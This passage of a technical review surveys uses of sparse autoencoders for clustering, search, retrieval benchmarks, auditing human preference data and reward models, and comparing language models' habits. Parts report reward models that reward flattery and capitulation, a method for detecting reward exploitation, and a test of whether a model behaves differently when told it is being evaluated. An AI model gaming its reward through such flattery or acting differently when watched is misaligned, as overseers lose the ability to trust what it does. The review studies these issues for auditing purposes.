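Jiang and colleagues apply the same idea to clustering, using the SAE for Llama 3.3 70B. The analyst supplies one or more phrases, and the program keeps the latents whose labels have the most similar dense embeddings, for example the top 100 per phrase. If the request is broad, such as grouping news by topic, a language model can suggest phrases like "sports" and "politics". The program then binarises the remaining latents and compares every pair of texts. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of latents active in two texts, their Jaccard similarity is

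$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose a cheerful football report activates latents for football, stadiums, scores, joy and hope. A gloomy one activates football, stadiums, scores, grief and anger, and a cheerful phone review activates phones, batteries, screens, joy and hope. With all latents included, the two football reports share three of their seven distinct latents (0.43) and the two cheerful texts share two of eight (0.25), so the football reports cluster together. If the analyst keeps only the emotion latents, the similarities become 0 and 1, and the cheerful texts cluster together instead.

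Spectral clustering uses these similarities to group the texts. It treats them as a network, with stronger links between more similar texts, and cuts the network where the links are weak. A language model then labels each group based on its five most over-represented latents and its five most central texts.

Jiang and colleagues first tested this on 960 news paragraphs that a language model had written to vary in topic, sentiment, writing style, and whether they dealt with the past, present or future. The SAE embedding recovered each of the four groupings more precisely than the two baselines, which kept grouping the paragraphs by topic. One baseline was an ordinary dense embedding. The other was an instruction-tuned embedding, which takes a written instruction along with the text and is the obvious way to get the same control without an SAE. The synthetic paragraphs probably have cleaner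 distinctions than real news.

The second test used 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Jiang and colleagues kept the 500 latents whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning".

| Embedding | Groups, with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dense | Time, distance and speed (0.42); money (0.94); counting objects (0.98) |
| Instruction-tuned, asked for reasoning style | Time (0.52); money (0.98); counting objects (0.88) |
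| SAE, filtered | "First" and "then" (0.75); "so" and "since" (0.55); direct working (0.73) |

Only the SAE grouped the solutions by how they were written. Its average accuracy is lower, at 0.68 against 0.78 for the dense embedding, but the two methods grouped the solutions by different properties. A language model assigns each text to a group using only the group descriptions, and accuracy is the share of a group's members that it assigns back to that group. Random guessing among three groups would give about 0.33. A high score means that the description conveys what the members share. Problems about money are easy to tell from problems about counting, but reasoning styles overlap more, since one solution can contain both "first" and "so". The score also doesn't penalise a description for attracting texts from other groups, so a vague description that matched every text would score well.

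Jiang and colleagues also checked whether the dense embedding contained the SAE clusters in some less obvious form. They measured how tight each cluster was in the dense space compared with random sets of texts. Clusters found with the dense embedding were 16 to 46 standard deviations tighter than random, but the SAE clusters were only 2 to 4 standard deviations tighter, so someone using the dense embedding would have been very unlikely to find the SAE clusters.

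Results on other collections were less consistent. Jiang and colleagues grouped film descriptions by how they presented the characters, and the accuracy of the five SAE clusters ranged from 0.17 to 0.71. The worst cluster, about people uniting for a common purpose, did no better than guessing. When they grouped chatbot prompts into 50 clusters, the SAE clusters were about as accurate overall as those from dense embeddings, but their accuracy varied more. One SAE cluster was labelled "Single-topic prompts", which is too general to be useful to an analyst.

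Clustering with SAE embeddings did not recover the sentiment or emotion labels that earlier researchers had given to tweets. Jiang and colleagues found no combination of phrases and number of latents that worked. General-purpose dense embeddings also failed, but models fine-tuned for sentiment or emotion did well. SAE clustering probably failed because nothing in an SAE's training makes similar texts get similar codes. If an SAE has many latents for kinds of sadness and few for surprise, the clusters may separate two kinds of sadness before they separate sadness from surprise. Jaccard similarity makes this worse because it treats latents for "grief" and "sorrow" as no more alike than latents for "grief" and "recipes".

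### Searching for a property

Most search engines look for texts about something. An analyst of chatbot replies may instead want replies that flatter the user or hedge. For such queries, Jiang and colleagues match the query to latent labels by dense embedding, and a language model can then discard irrelevant latents and put the rest in order. Each document $d$ gets the score

$$s(d) = \sum_i w_i\,v_i(d)$$

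where $v_i(d)$ is the max-pooled activation of latent $i$, and $w_i$ is a weight that favours the best matches. A temperature setting controls how far the weight spreads beyond the top latent. Relying almost entirely on the top latent worked badly on every dataset, because single labels are too narrow and imprecise.

Ordinary search uses a dense embedding that represents the query's meaning, so the query "model stuck in repetitive loop" retrieves texts that discuss the problem, such as a remark that "the context memory is getting corrupted". The SAE method returned texts that loop, including a recipe that listed the same tomato, onion, garlic and cilantro over and over. It compares the query only with the label of a latent, "Model is stuck in a repetitive output loop", and then scores documents by how strongly they activate that latent. A looping recipe can activate it without containing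 any word for repetition.

A language model can help dense-embedding search by writing examples of what the analyst wants. In the strongest baseline, it wrote up to 20 phrases that might occur in a matching text. The program then searched for each phrase with OpenAI's embeddings and merged the rankings. For the loop query, one of the phrases repeated "The sky is blue", and the top result was "Grass is green." On a longer version of the query, average precision was 0.13 for this baseline and 0.53 for the SAE. Average precision is found by calculating, at each relevant text in the ranking, the share of results so far that are relevant, and then averaging these shares. If the only two relevant texts rank first and fourth, average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75.

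The full test covered six datasets of 10,000 texts, with 30 to 50 queries for each. A language model decided which texts were relevant. The table gives the mean average precision over the queries.

| Dataset | OpenAI with invented phrases | SAE | Both rankings merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Chatbot replies | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
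| The Pile | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

The other baselines were plain embeddings from OpenAI, Google and Qwen; Google's embeddings with invented phrases; and BM25, a classic formula for ranking texts by matching words, with keywords from a language model. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the SAE generally matches or beats all of them, but it was clearly behind the strongest one on chatbot prompts. They chose the temperature and the number of phrases by the average score on these same datasets, which slightly inflates both methods' scores. The merged ranking was best on five of the six datasets, so the two methods find partly different texts.

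Performance varied far more between queries than between methods. The SAE raised average precision from 0.24 to 0.81 for prompts that mix languages, but lowered it from 0.72 to 0.11 for requests to tell a story. The SAE method can also make the mistake it avoids in the loop example. When the query asked for brief replies, the top latent was "Instructions requesting brief or concise responses", which describes requests for brevity rather than brief replies, and the score fell from 0.66 to 0.43.

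Jiang and colleagues attribute the SAE's better results on text from language models and on the Pile to its training on chatbot conversations. Relabelling the latents with texts from the Pile and chats also improved results on similar datasets. The table only partly supports this explanation, because the largest leads over the strongest baseline were on reasoning traces and short stories, and the only clear loss was on chatbot prompts. With the smaller Gemma models, wider SAEs helped more than a larger reader model did.

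A language model can also improve either method by re-sorting its 50 best results. After re-sorting, the SAE had more relevant texts in its top ten on three datasets, and the OpenAI baseline had more on the other three. For someone who only reads the top ten results, a dense embedding followed by a language model may therefore work about as well as the SAE, and it doesn't require running every document through a 70-billion-parameter model.

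The simplest alternative is to have a language model check every text. At the prices in the HypotheSAEs guide, checking 10,000 texts the length of a restaurant review for one property costs about 90 cents. This is cheap and more direct for a handful of queries on a collection of that size, but SAE embeddings become worthwhile with millions of documents or many properties.

### Sparse codes on standard search benchmarks

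Most other work on sparse codes for search aims at accuracy and speed. Search engines have long used an inverted index, which lists the documents containing each word, so the engine only reads the lists for the words in the query. SPLADE, a widely used neural method, uses a language model to assign weights to words, including related words that the text doesn't contain. An SAE can replace the words with latents, which should let synonyms and translations share an entry in the index.

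SAE latents from ordinary dense embeddings work for search to some extent. In *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025), Park, Kim and Ko built a search index from an SAE trained on the embedding model SimLM. On MS MARCO, the index had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.368, compared with 0.411 for SimLM and 0.183 for BM25. In *Latent Terms* (2026), Clavié, Lee and colleagues found that SAEs not adjusted for search extract a vocabulary from dense models that suits BM25, because its terms have roughly the same frequency distribution as words.

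Newer systems also train the language model for search. Zong, Vast and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Concepts*, trained an SAE on a small language model and then fine-tuned both. Formal, Louis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Retrieval Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, froze a ready-made SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and fine-tuned only the language model. Their system, SPLARE, was the first of its kind to rival the best dense models on MMTEB, a large multilingual benchmark. Accuracy kept rising as they widened the SAE from 16,000 latents to a million; a word vocabulary can't be widened this way. Searching 8.8 million passages took about 5 milliseconds per query, excluding query encoding. When they kept only 100 latents per document, accuracy fell by 2%, compared with more than 6% for a word-based version of the same model.

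*SPARSEUP* (Formal, Erbacher and colleagues, November 2026) compared the main approaches using models trained in very similar ways. Its results are under those of Zong and colleagues in the table. The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the most relevant documents come first among the top ten.

| Comparison | System | Representation | Average on 13 BEIR datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
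| Zong and colleagues | BM25 | Words in the text | 43.7 |
| | SPLADE | Weighted words | 48.8 |
| | SAE-SPLADE, 8 latents per token | Latents | 49.2 |
| | ColBERTv2 | One dense vector per token | 50.0 |
| SPARSEUP | DenseOn | One dense vector per text | 57.9 |
| | SlideOn | Latents | 58.7 |
| | LateOn | One dense vector per token | 58.9 |
| | SPARSEUP-v2 | Weighted words | 59.2 |

In each comparison, latents and weighted words score less than a point apart. The two sets of neural systems differ by roughly nine points because one uses newer models and training. This gap is much larger than any effect of choosing between words, latents and dense vectors.

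The experiments by Zong and colleagues also suggest that the SAE contributes little here and that most of the performance comes from training for search. Their system needed less than half as much computation per comparison as SPLADE, but limiting SPLADE to eight words per token removed the difference. When they skipped the SAE's training and started from random directions, the score on MS MARCO fell only from 37.6 to 36.8, though searches required more computation.

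Other researchers use sparse codes purely to save computation. *Beyond Matryoshka* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed them as an alternative to shortened dense embeddings. In a later version, *CSRv2* (2026), codes with two active entries perform as well as shortened embeddings of 32 numbers. Two entries are too few to record a text's subject, tone and format separately, so an analyst could not filter such a code by phrase.

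These benchmarks score a system on how highly it ranks relevant passages, not on whether people can interpret its latents. Fine-tuning may also change what a latent responds to, even if the SAE stays frozen, because the SAE's input activations change. An analyst who wants to filter a search model's latents by phrase should therefore relabel them after fine-tuning.

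## Audits of human preference data and reward models

Chatbot developers collect many human choices between two responses to the same prompt, and train their models to produce the kind of response people chose. This makes models more useful, but it can also make them flatter users or sound too certain. A developer who wants to know which traits people's choices favour has much the same problem as an editor who wants to learn from pairs of headlines and their click counts. Each example is two texts and a winner, and nobody has a full list of the concepts that might matter.

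### Why a reward model does not explain choices

The usual way to learn from such data is to train a reward model. This is a language model with a different last layer, which outputs a single score for a response instead of probabilities for the next word. For a prompt $p$ and responses $A$ and $B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big(r(p,A) - r(p,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

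where $r$ is the score. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Scores of 2 and 1 give a 73% chance that the first response wins, and so do scores of 12 and 11, because only the difference counts. The developer then uses the scores in place of human judges to train a chatbot.

A reward model can predict choices well, but its scores don't show whether a response was rewarded for being correct, polite or long. Researchers can test only for biases they have already thought of. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used tests of this kind on five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, flattery and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work on them. It also found new biases towards the styles of particular models and towards answers in a particular position.

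### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, adapted HypotheSAEs to find such concepts automatically. Their procedure, WIMHF, distinguishes a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the ways the two responses in a pair consistently differ, from its expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict which response people choose. If both responses always use bullet points, or neither ever does, no number of votes can show whether people like bullet points.

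WIMHF first finds the measurable preferences. It computes a dense embedding of each response in a pair, subtracts one from the other, and trains an SAE on the differences. The SAE has only 32 latents, with an average of four active per pair. It keeps the largest activations across a batch of pairs, so a pair with many differences can have more active latents than a pair with few.

Unlike in most SAEs, the latents can be negative. A latent for emoji is positive if $A$ has more emoji, negative if $B$ does, and zero if neither does. When Movva and colleagues tried the usual version, which sets negative values to zero, the SAE learned redundant latents, one for emoji in $A$ and another for emoji in $B$.

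GPT-5 then writes five candidate labels for each latent, each based on five pairs with high activations. To score a label, a smaller model reads 300 held-out pairs on which the latent is active and marks which response shows the concept more. Fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the latent's values. WIMHF keeps the label with the highest fidelity if the correlation is statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. With 300 pairs and 32 latents, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, so a label can pass even if it accounts for only 3% of the variation in its latent. Movva and colleagues advise reading examples before relying on a label.

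An average of 19.6 of the SAE's 32 latents passed, compared with 12.7 for the 32 embedding entries that varied most and 4.9 for principal components, which are both simpler ways of splitting up the embedding differences. As with headlines and reviews, the SAE's main contribution was features that a language model could describe.

The last step uses the human choices. For each latent $z_j$, WIMHF fits the regression

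$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

where $\ell$ is the difference in word count. People often prefer longer responses, and without this control many of the latents that predict choices would be stand-ins for length. To make the results easier to read, Movva and colleagues report the change in win rate, meaning how much more often $A$ wins when $A$ shows the concept than when $B$ does, at equal length. The order of the responses is random, so a change of −30 points means that responses with the concept win about 35% of the time and their rivals 65%.

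### How well 32 latents account for human choices

Movva and colleagues applied WIMHF to seven datasets, after removing non-English text and prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions. On five of the datasets, they compared how well the SAE, a linear model on the full embeddings, and a reward model fine-tuned from Llama 3.2 3B predicted held-out choices. The table gives the AUC.

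| Dataset | SAE | Embeddings | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 |

On average, the latents achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The share was 93% on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so an audit of HH-RLHF leaves most of what drives the choices unexplained. A larger SAE would not help much there, because most of the gap is between the reward model and the embeddings, before the SAE is applied. One reason may be that WIMHF embeds the responses without the prompt. Adding terms for how prompt and response relate raised the embeddings' AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674 but made little difference on average across datasets.

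Some contributors to the Community Alignment dataset also explained in writing why they preferred a response. Movva and colleagues had not used these explanations, so they could check the latents against them. A language model found that at least one of the response pair's four most active latents matched the person's explanation in 60.4% of 5,000 cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive latents. The high rate for random latents suggests that many labels are broad enough to fit many explanations. The test also ignored direction, so a latent for sustainability counted as a match whether the person liked or disliked the mention of it. The results therefore support the claim that the latents represent things people notice, but not the estimates of how those things affect preferences.

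Three machine-learning researchers from outside the project rated 47 latents that predicted choices on five datasets. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. The raters judged whether the concepts were clear and worth exploring, not whether they were true. Movva and colleagues describe this as a basic "sniff test".

### What the datasets can measure

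Contributors to PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to start conversations about values, but the two datasets measure different things. The responses in PRISM differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with a topic such as abortion at all. Those in Community Alignment differ in content, such as whether they give practical steps or advice about mindset, or whether they recommend luxury or budget options.

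Movva and colleagues attribute this to how the responses were produced. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models with settings that make the output more random, while Community Alignment's came from a single model instructed to give four answers with "diverse values". The comparison doesn't require human choices, so a developer could run it on a new set of responses before paying anyone to judge them.

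The number of latents limits what such a comparison can find. On Community Alignment, an SAE with 128 latents produced 72 distinct concepts with good labels, compared with 24 from the standard SAE with 32. Across the datasets, the larger SAEs did not predict choices better and a larger share of their latents were redundant, so Movva and colleagues stayed with 32. A larger SAE might still suit someone who wants a full inventory of how responses differ.

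### What people chose

WIMHF found that direct answers and structured formatting were preferred in nearly every dataset. These preferences were already known, and other automatic methods find them too. *UNMASK* (2026), for example, found effects of length and formatting in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, without any instruction to look for them. Most of the other preferences WIMHF found were specific to one dataset.

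| Dataset | Concept | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Writes in prose instead of lists | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
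| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

LMArena is a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. Movva and colleagues read the pairs that most strongly activated a refusal latent and found that one response had rightly refused a toxic request. Visitors nearly always chose the other response, which often contained harmful or sexual material. Responses that avoided sexual descriptions also lost by 14 points, even after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal. Flipping the labels of the pairs that most strongly activated the refusal latent made a reward model trained on the data safer and changed the chatbots' ratings on the leaderboard.

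Contributors to Community Alignment tended to reject responses that emphasised sustainability. Movva and colleagues looked at the texts and concluded that this was because sustainability had nothing to do with the question. One person asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing response urged putting sustainability first, then suggested renting or buying second-hand. The instruction to write answers with diverse values probably produced many such digressions. The rejections do not necessarily mean that the contributors are indifferent to the environment, since 75% of them describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

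This explanation is plausible but rests on reading examples, because WIMHF leaves out the prompt and so cannot separate relevant mentions from irrelevant ones. Whether or not it is correct, a reward model trained on this data may learn to penalise mentions of sustainability even when someone asks how to heat a house with less carbon. Similarly, one trained on HH-RLHF may learn to penalise all uncertainty, although people may only have wanted an answer where one was possible.

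Each dataset has its own SAE, so Movva and colleagues could not use the latents to compare the same concept across datasets. Instead, they had GPT-5-mini mark which response showed each of 12 concepts more, in 10,000 pairs per dataset, and again controlled for length. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. An informal tone greatly raised the win rate on LMArena, but on PRISM it had the largest negative effect of all the concepts tested. A critical stance that stressed harms raised the win rate on Reddit and lowered it on Community Alignment.

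Besides having a different audience, the Reddit data consists of comments written by people, and the preferred comment is the one with at least twice as many upvotes as the other. A joke that amused passing readers can therefore beat the advice that the original poster needed. The differences between datasets still matter to developers, who often mix several. For example, a model trained on both LMArena and HH-RLHF receives opposite signals about whether to refuse a harmful request.

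### Preferences that differ between people

A change in win rate is an average, and it can hide disagreement. Many contributors to Community Alignment judged enough conversations for Movva and colleagues to estimate an effect for each person. They replaced the single coefficient $\beta_j$ with one for each person $a$, drawn from a bell curve:

$$\beta_{j,a} \sim N(\beta_j, \tau_j^2)$$

The larger $\tau_j$ is, the more people disagree about latent $j$. The latent for prose instead of lists had the largest value, 0.42, and the next largest was 0.22. Most people disliked prose (the average coefficient was −0.37), but an estimated 18% preferred it. This preference also varied with age, gender and education. Opinions of responses that emphasised sustainability or offered cultural and spiritual reflections varied with political views.

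These estimates allow a developer to personalise one concept at a time. Movva and colleagues first fitted a general model to the choices of people who had judged few conversations. For each person who had judged more, they used one to 16 conversations to adjust only the coefficient for prose, and tested the result on that person's remaining choices. The adjustment starts from the general coefficient, and $\tau_j$ limits how far a few choices can move it. The AUC rose with the number of conversations, by up to 1.1% with 16. With only a few conversations, it rose faster if the researchers chose conversations whose responses differed most in their use of lists.

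The improvement is small, and fully personalised reward models may gain more. But a developer who adapts the model to every preference may give each user answers that match their politics. With named latents, the developer can adapt the formatting and leave political content alone. Movva and colleagues tested this on the one dataset with enough choices per person, and even its data was too sparse to adjust many latents at once.

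### Asking a language model for the principles

The closest alternative without an SAE is *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), or ICAI. A constitution here is a short list of principles for judging responses. ICAI searches for the list that best helps a language model reproduce the human choices. A language model reads individual pairs of responses and proposes principles that could explain the choice between them. ICAI then clusters similar principles, keeps one from each cluster, and discards those that predict the choices poorly.

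Movva and colleagues took the ten strongest concepts from each method on five datasets and counted how many were statistically significant.

| Dataset | Separate regressions: WIMHF / ICAI | Joint regression: WIMHF / ICAI |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 7 / 4 | 7 / 3 |
| Community Alignment | 9 / 5 | 7 / 1 |
| HH-RLHF | 9 / 7 | 7 / 6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 8 / 8 | 4 / 8 |
| Reddit | 10 / 4 | 9 / 3 |
| Total of 50 | 43 / 28 | 34 / 21 |

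WIMHF produced about 1.5 times as many significant concepts as ICAI in separate regressions, and slightly more than that when both methods' concepts were included in one regression. ICAI did better in the joint regression on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. This may be because the choices there depend mostly on whether a response helps with something harmful, a concept that a language model would readily suggest.

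None of ICAI's principles for LMArena covered the preference for unsafe responses or for headings and lists, the two results a developer would most want to know about. ICAI tended to produce general principles, such as answering "with creativity and clarity", which can be true and significant but of little use to someone deciding which data to remove. The two methods partly complement each other, since each found significant concepts that the other's concepts did not account for.

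This comparison comes from the WIMHF paper itself, which used ICAI's own settings, and a newer language model might propose more specific principles. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for only 50 pairs of responses scored by one reward model, and condensed them into six ways a response might gain an undeserved score, including padding, prestigious-sounding language and putting numbers on uncertainty. Fine-tuning on data designed to counter these tricks made three reward models more robust to superficial cues. Developers can therefore find biases to act on without an SAE, though 50 pairs would rarely reveal an uncommon one.

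*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) also uses a language model, which writes reasons for choosing either option in a pair and condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, without using any human choices. In two preregistered experiments with about 450 people each, on moral dilemmas and films, these dimensions improved predictions of each person's choices. The dimensions covered 47% to 58% of the variation that the same number of principal components could capture in dilemmas, films and wines, but only 14% in chatbot responses. The reasons a language model readily produces may therefore omit most of the differences between chatbot responses. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test whether an SAE would cover more.

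Some preferences may be impossible to state as a list of concepts. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) pooled the concepts from four discovery methods, including HypotheSAEs and HypoGeniC, and compared predictions based on those concepts with those of a model trained on the full texts. The data covered 317 million real judgements, such as upvotes, prizes and acceptances by editors. They estimate that stated criteria capture at least 85% of the shared preferences in coding, maths, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. These estimates allow for useful criteria that all four methods missed. The study did not cover chatbot conversations, but the result suggests that part of WIMHF's gap to the reward model would remain even with a perfect list of concepts.

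### Looking inside the reward model

A reward model's preferences come partly from its earlier training, so an audit of the preference data cannot reveal all of them. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models based on Llama and on Gemma favour different values, even when they are trained on the same preference data. To find these inherited preferences, researchers have to study the reward model itself, and some have trained SAEs on its activations.

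Luke Marks, Abdullah and colleagues made a first attempt on models with at most 410 million parameters. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) then studied a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on HH-RLHF in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs with about 32,000 latents on each of six layers. To find the latents that mattered, they took the 2,000 pairs with the largest difference in score, estimated how removing each latent would change the scores, and then actually removed the 300 most promising ones, one at a time.

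Several of these latents responded to crude cues. One was active on "I don't know", and removing it raised a response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Others lowered the score of any response with a web address. Riggs and Brinkmann then tested these findings on responses they wrote themselves. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score considerably, and so did conceding an error and telling the user they were right. Made-up web addresses scored worse than an irrelevant fact about Paris. Unlike WIMHF's regressions, these experiments show what causes the score to change. But removing the latents rarely accounted for the whole difference, so other parts of the model also contributed.

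Readers of the post questioned whether the SAE had been necessary. A developer could instead notice that many high-scoring responses contain "thank you", then test whether adding the phrase to other responses raises their scores. One commenter believed that the large laboratories already work this way, and asked whether the latents did any better. Riggs and Brinkmann had not run that comparison, but replied that the latents help to isolate an effect. Someone who shortens a response, for example, may also remove its final full stop without realising that the model rewards punctuation.

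Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, looked for concepts related to safety in reward models that they had trained on about 102,000 safety comparisons. They ranked 16,384 latents by

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

where $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the latent's total activation on preferred and rejected responses, and $C$ is a constant that stops rarely active latents from dominating. GPT-4o then rated the top latents for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 with the highest rating. They used these latents to choose which comparisons to flip or delete before retraining.

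The filter limits the search to latents related to safety, so it discards others that separate preferred from rejected responses. An auditor looking for accidental patterns would want to see those. GPT-4o described the top latent as content that engages in or promotes harmful material, yet its score is positive (0.59), which means it is more active in the preferred responses. The latent may instead respond to answers that discuss harm in order to reject it.

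*IR³* (2026) aims to detect when a trained chatbot is exploiting its reward. The method reconstructs a reward function, then uses an SAE to split each score into contributions from separate latents, so that a person can check which latents raise the score of a bad response.

### Reward models built from latents

Other researchers use SAEs to build a better or more efficient reward model, and label the latents only afterwards, if at all. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) compare how often each latent of an existing SAE is active on preferred and on rejected responses, and select the 128 latents that most favour each side. They then project the language model's original activations onto the 256 corresponding directions, and a small network converts the results into a score. SparseRM trains less than 1% as many parameters as the other reward models they tested. With only 1,000 labelled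 examples, it was more accurate than the others on questions about truthfulness, and more accurate than most of them on two safety datasets.

SparseRM's first step resembles a corpus comparison, so someone could read the labels of the 256 latents as hypotheses about what people prefer, but Liu and colleagues do not test them as hypotheses. The score is also hard to explain, because all 256 numbers are usually nonzero and the network combines them.

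In contrast, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, designed their model, SARM, so that every score is a simple sum:

$$r(p,A) = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

SARM runs the prompt and response through the first half of a language model, encodes the last token's activations with a frozen SAE, and scores the response using a learned weight $w_i$ for each latent $z_i$. GPT-4o labels the latents after training. A latent for ethical considerations has a positive weight, and one for harmful advice has a negative weight. Increasing the weight of a safety-related latent raised the scores of safe responses to risky prompts and barely changed other scores.

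The largest version of SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1 and 71.8 for a conventional reward model nearly twice SARM's size. Replacing the SAE's encoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, so the SAE made the model more accurate as well as easier to interpret.

The explanations are less simple than the formula suggests. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SARM's settings allow 192 latents to be active at once, compared with WIMHF's average of four. Some labels also fit their examples loosely. The example texts for the "ethical considerations" latent include a polite offer to answer more questions, which suggests that the latent may partly reward the kind of courtesy that Riggs and Brinkmann found. Zhang and colleagues show that the weights control the scores, but they do not check whether the labelled concepts predict human choices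 on new responses.

*SteerRM* (2026) describes a way to correct a reward model without retraining it. The researchers write pairs of responses that differ only in format, find the SAE latents that respond to the difference, and suppress them when the model scores new responses. This use of an SAE removes a known bias, so an audit would have to come first.

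## Comparing language models through the text they write

Training on human preferences changes a model's manner as well as its skill, but benchmarks mostly measure skill, such as how many maths problems a model gets right. Even a test for flattery or risky advice can only detect what its designers set out to measure, as Kempf and colleagues point out. Two models with equal scores may differ in how often they hedge, use tables or ask what the user meant. A developer who has just retrained a model may want to find such habits without having to list them first.

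The corpus comparison described earlier can be used to compare language models by treating each model's replies to the same prompts as one corpus. A single reader model processes all the replies, so the method also works on closed models, whose activations outsiders cannot see. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the models' activations instead. It uses a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one set of latents from the activations of two models, in a version that can compare models with different architectures. This approach might reveal differences that don't appear in the text, but it requires access to both models' activations.

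### What sets one model apart

Jiang and colleagues collected replies to 1,000 chat prompts from ten leading models of 2025. They looked for traits peculiar to each of three models: xAI's Grok-4, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. An LLM judge then counted how often each proposed trait appeared. Each difference below is the gap, in percentage points, between the model and whichever of the other nine showed the trait most often.

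In their summary, Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities 20 points more often than any of the other models. The full list of verified hypotheses doesn't use quite that wording. The traits it lists for Grok-4 include asking for more context (46 points), adding disclaimers about reliability (20) and conceding that it may have misunderstood (19). One prompt was a riddle about eggs in a carton that ended by asking how many had left "the basket". Grok-4 pointed out that no basket had been mentioned before, answered under several readings, and offered to try again if the user had meant something else.

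Gemini 2.5 Pro opened replies with a phrase such as "Of course!" 51 percentage points more often than the next-highest model. GPT-OSS-120B used tables 38 points more often, and its replies contained malformed characters 35 points more often.

They also compared LLaVA-Next, a model that accepts images, with Vicuna-7B, the text model its language component was fine-tuned from. LLaVA-Next inserted stray words such as "everybody" and "nobody" into its replies. After refusing a sexual request, for instance, it added "nobody likes a dirty talker". The language model that wrote the hypotheses seems to have mistaken these words for appeals to common knowledge, and the judge found such appeals 16 points more often in LLaVA-Next's replies. The difference in frequency is real, but someone who read only the hypothesis would misunderstand what was wrong with the model.

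In a third kind of comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 2,000 programming problems under different instructions. When a system prompt told it that it was being evaluated, it began by stating the aim of the problem 23 percentage points more often than without a system prompt. When the prompt told it that it was deployed in production, it broke problems into steps 18 points more often. Both prompts made the model explain more, so these results don't establish that it behaves differently when tested. Perhaps any system prompt would have had this effect, which a neutral prompt could have helped to check.

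This design can show that one set of replies contains a trait more often than another, for these prompts and according to this judge, but not why. Grok-4's closing offers might come from its preference data, from examples its developers wrote, or from something else. The malformed characters might even come from the software that collected the replies. Deciding between such explanations requires an experiment or access to the training data.

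### Two language-model baselines and the cost

Jiang and colleagues compared the SAE with two pipelines based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In both, Gemini wrote notes for each prompt on how the target model's reply differed from the others. In the first pipeline, Gemini summarised these notes in batches of 100 prompts and condensed the summaries into hypotheses. In the second, a program embedded the notes and sorted them into ten clusters, and a language model described each cluster from its five most central notes. Each method could return up to ten hypotheses per comparison. The table shows how many passed the judge's check and their average difference in points.

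| Comparison | SAE | Summarised notes | Clustered notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 and nine others | 4 (32.9) | 3 (10.7) | 5 (14.7) |
| GPT-OSS-120B and nine others | 4 (22.4) | 5 (7.1) | 5 (16.6) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and nine others | 2 (26.1) | 1 (7.6) | 1 (13.1) |
| LLaVA-Next and Vicuna-7B | 4 (5.9) | 6 (3.7) | 4 (3.3) |
| Deployment prompt and none | 5 (16.0) | 8 (11.9) | 10 (10.0) |
| Evaluation prompt and none | 6 (18.6) | 9 (8.5) | 9 (13.8) |

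The SAE had the highest average every time. But the measure favours the SAE method, which selects latents by their difference in frequency, and this is close to what the judge then measures. The baselines don't count frequencies across documents.

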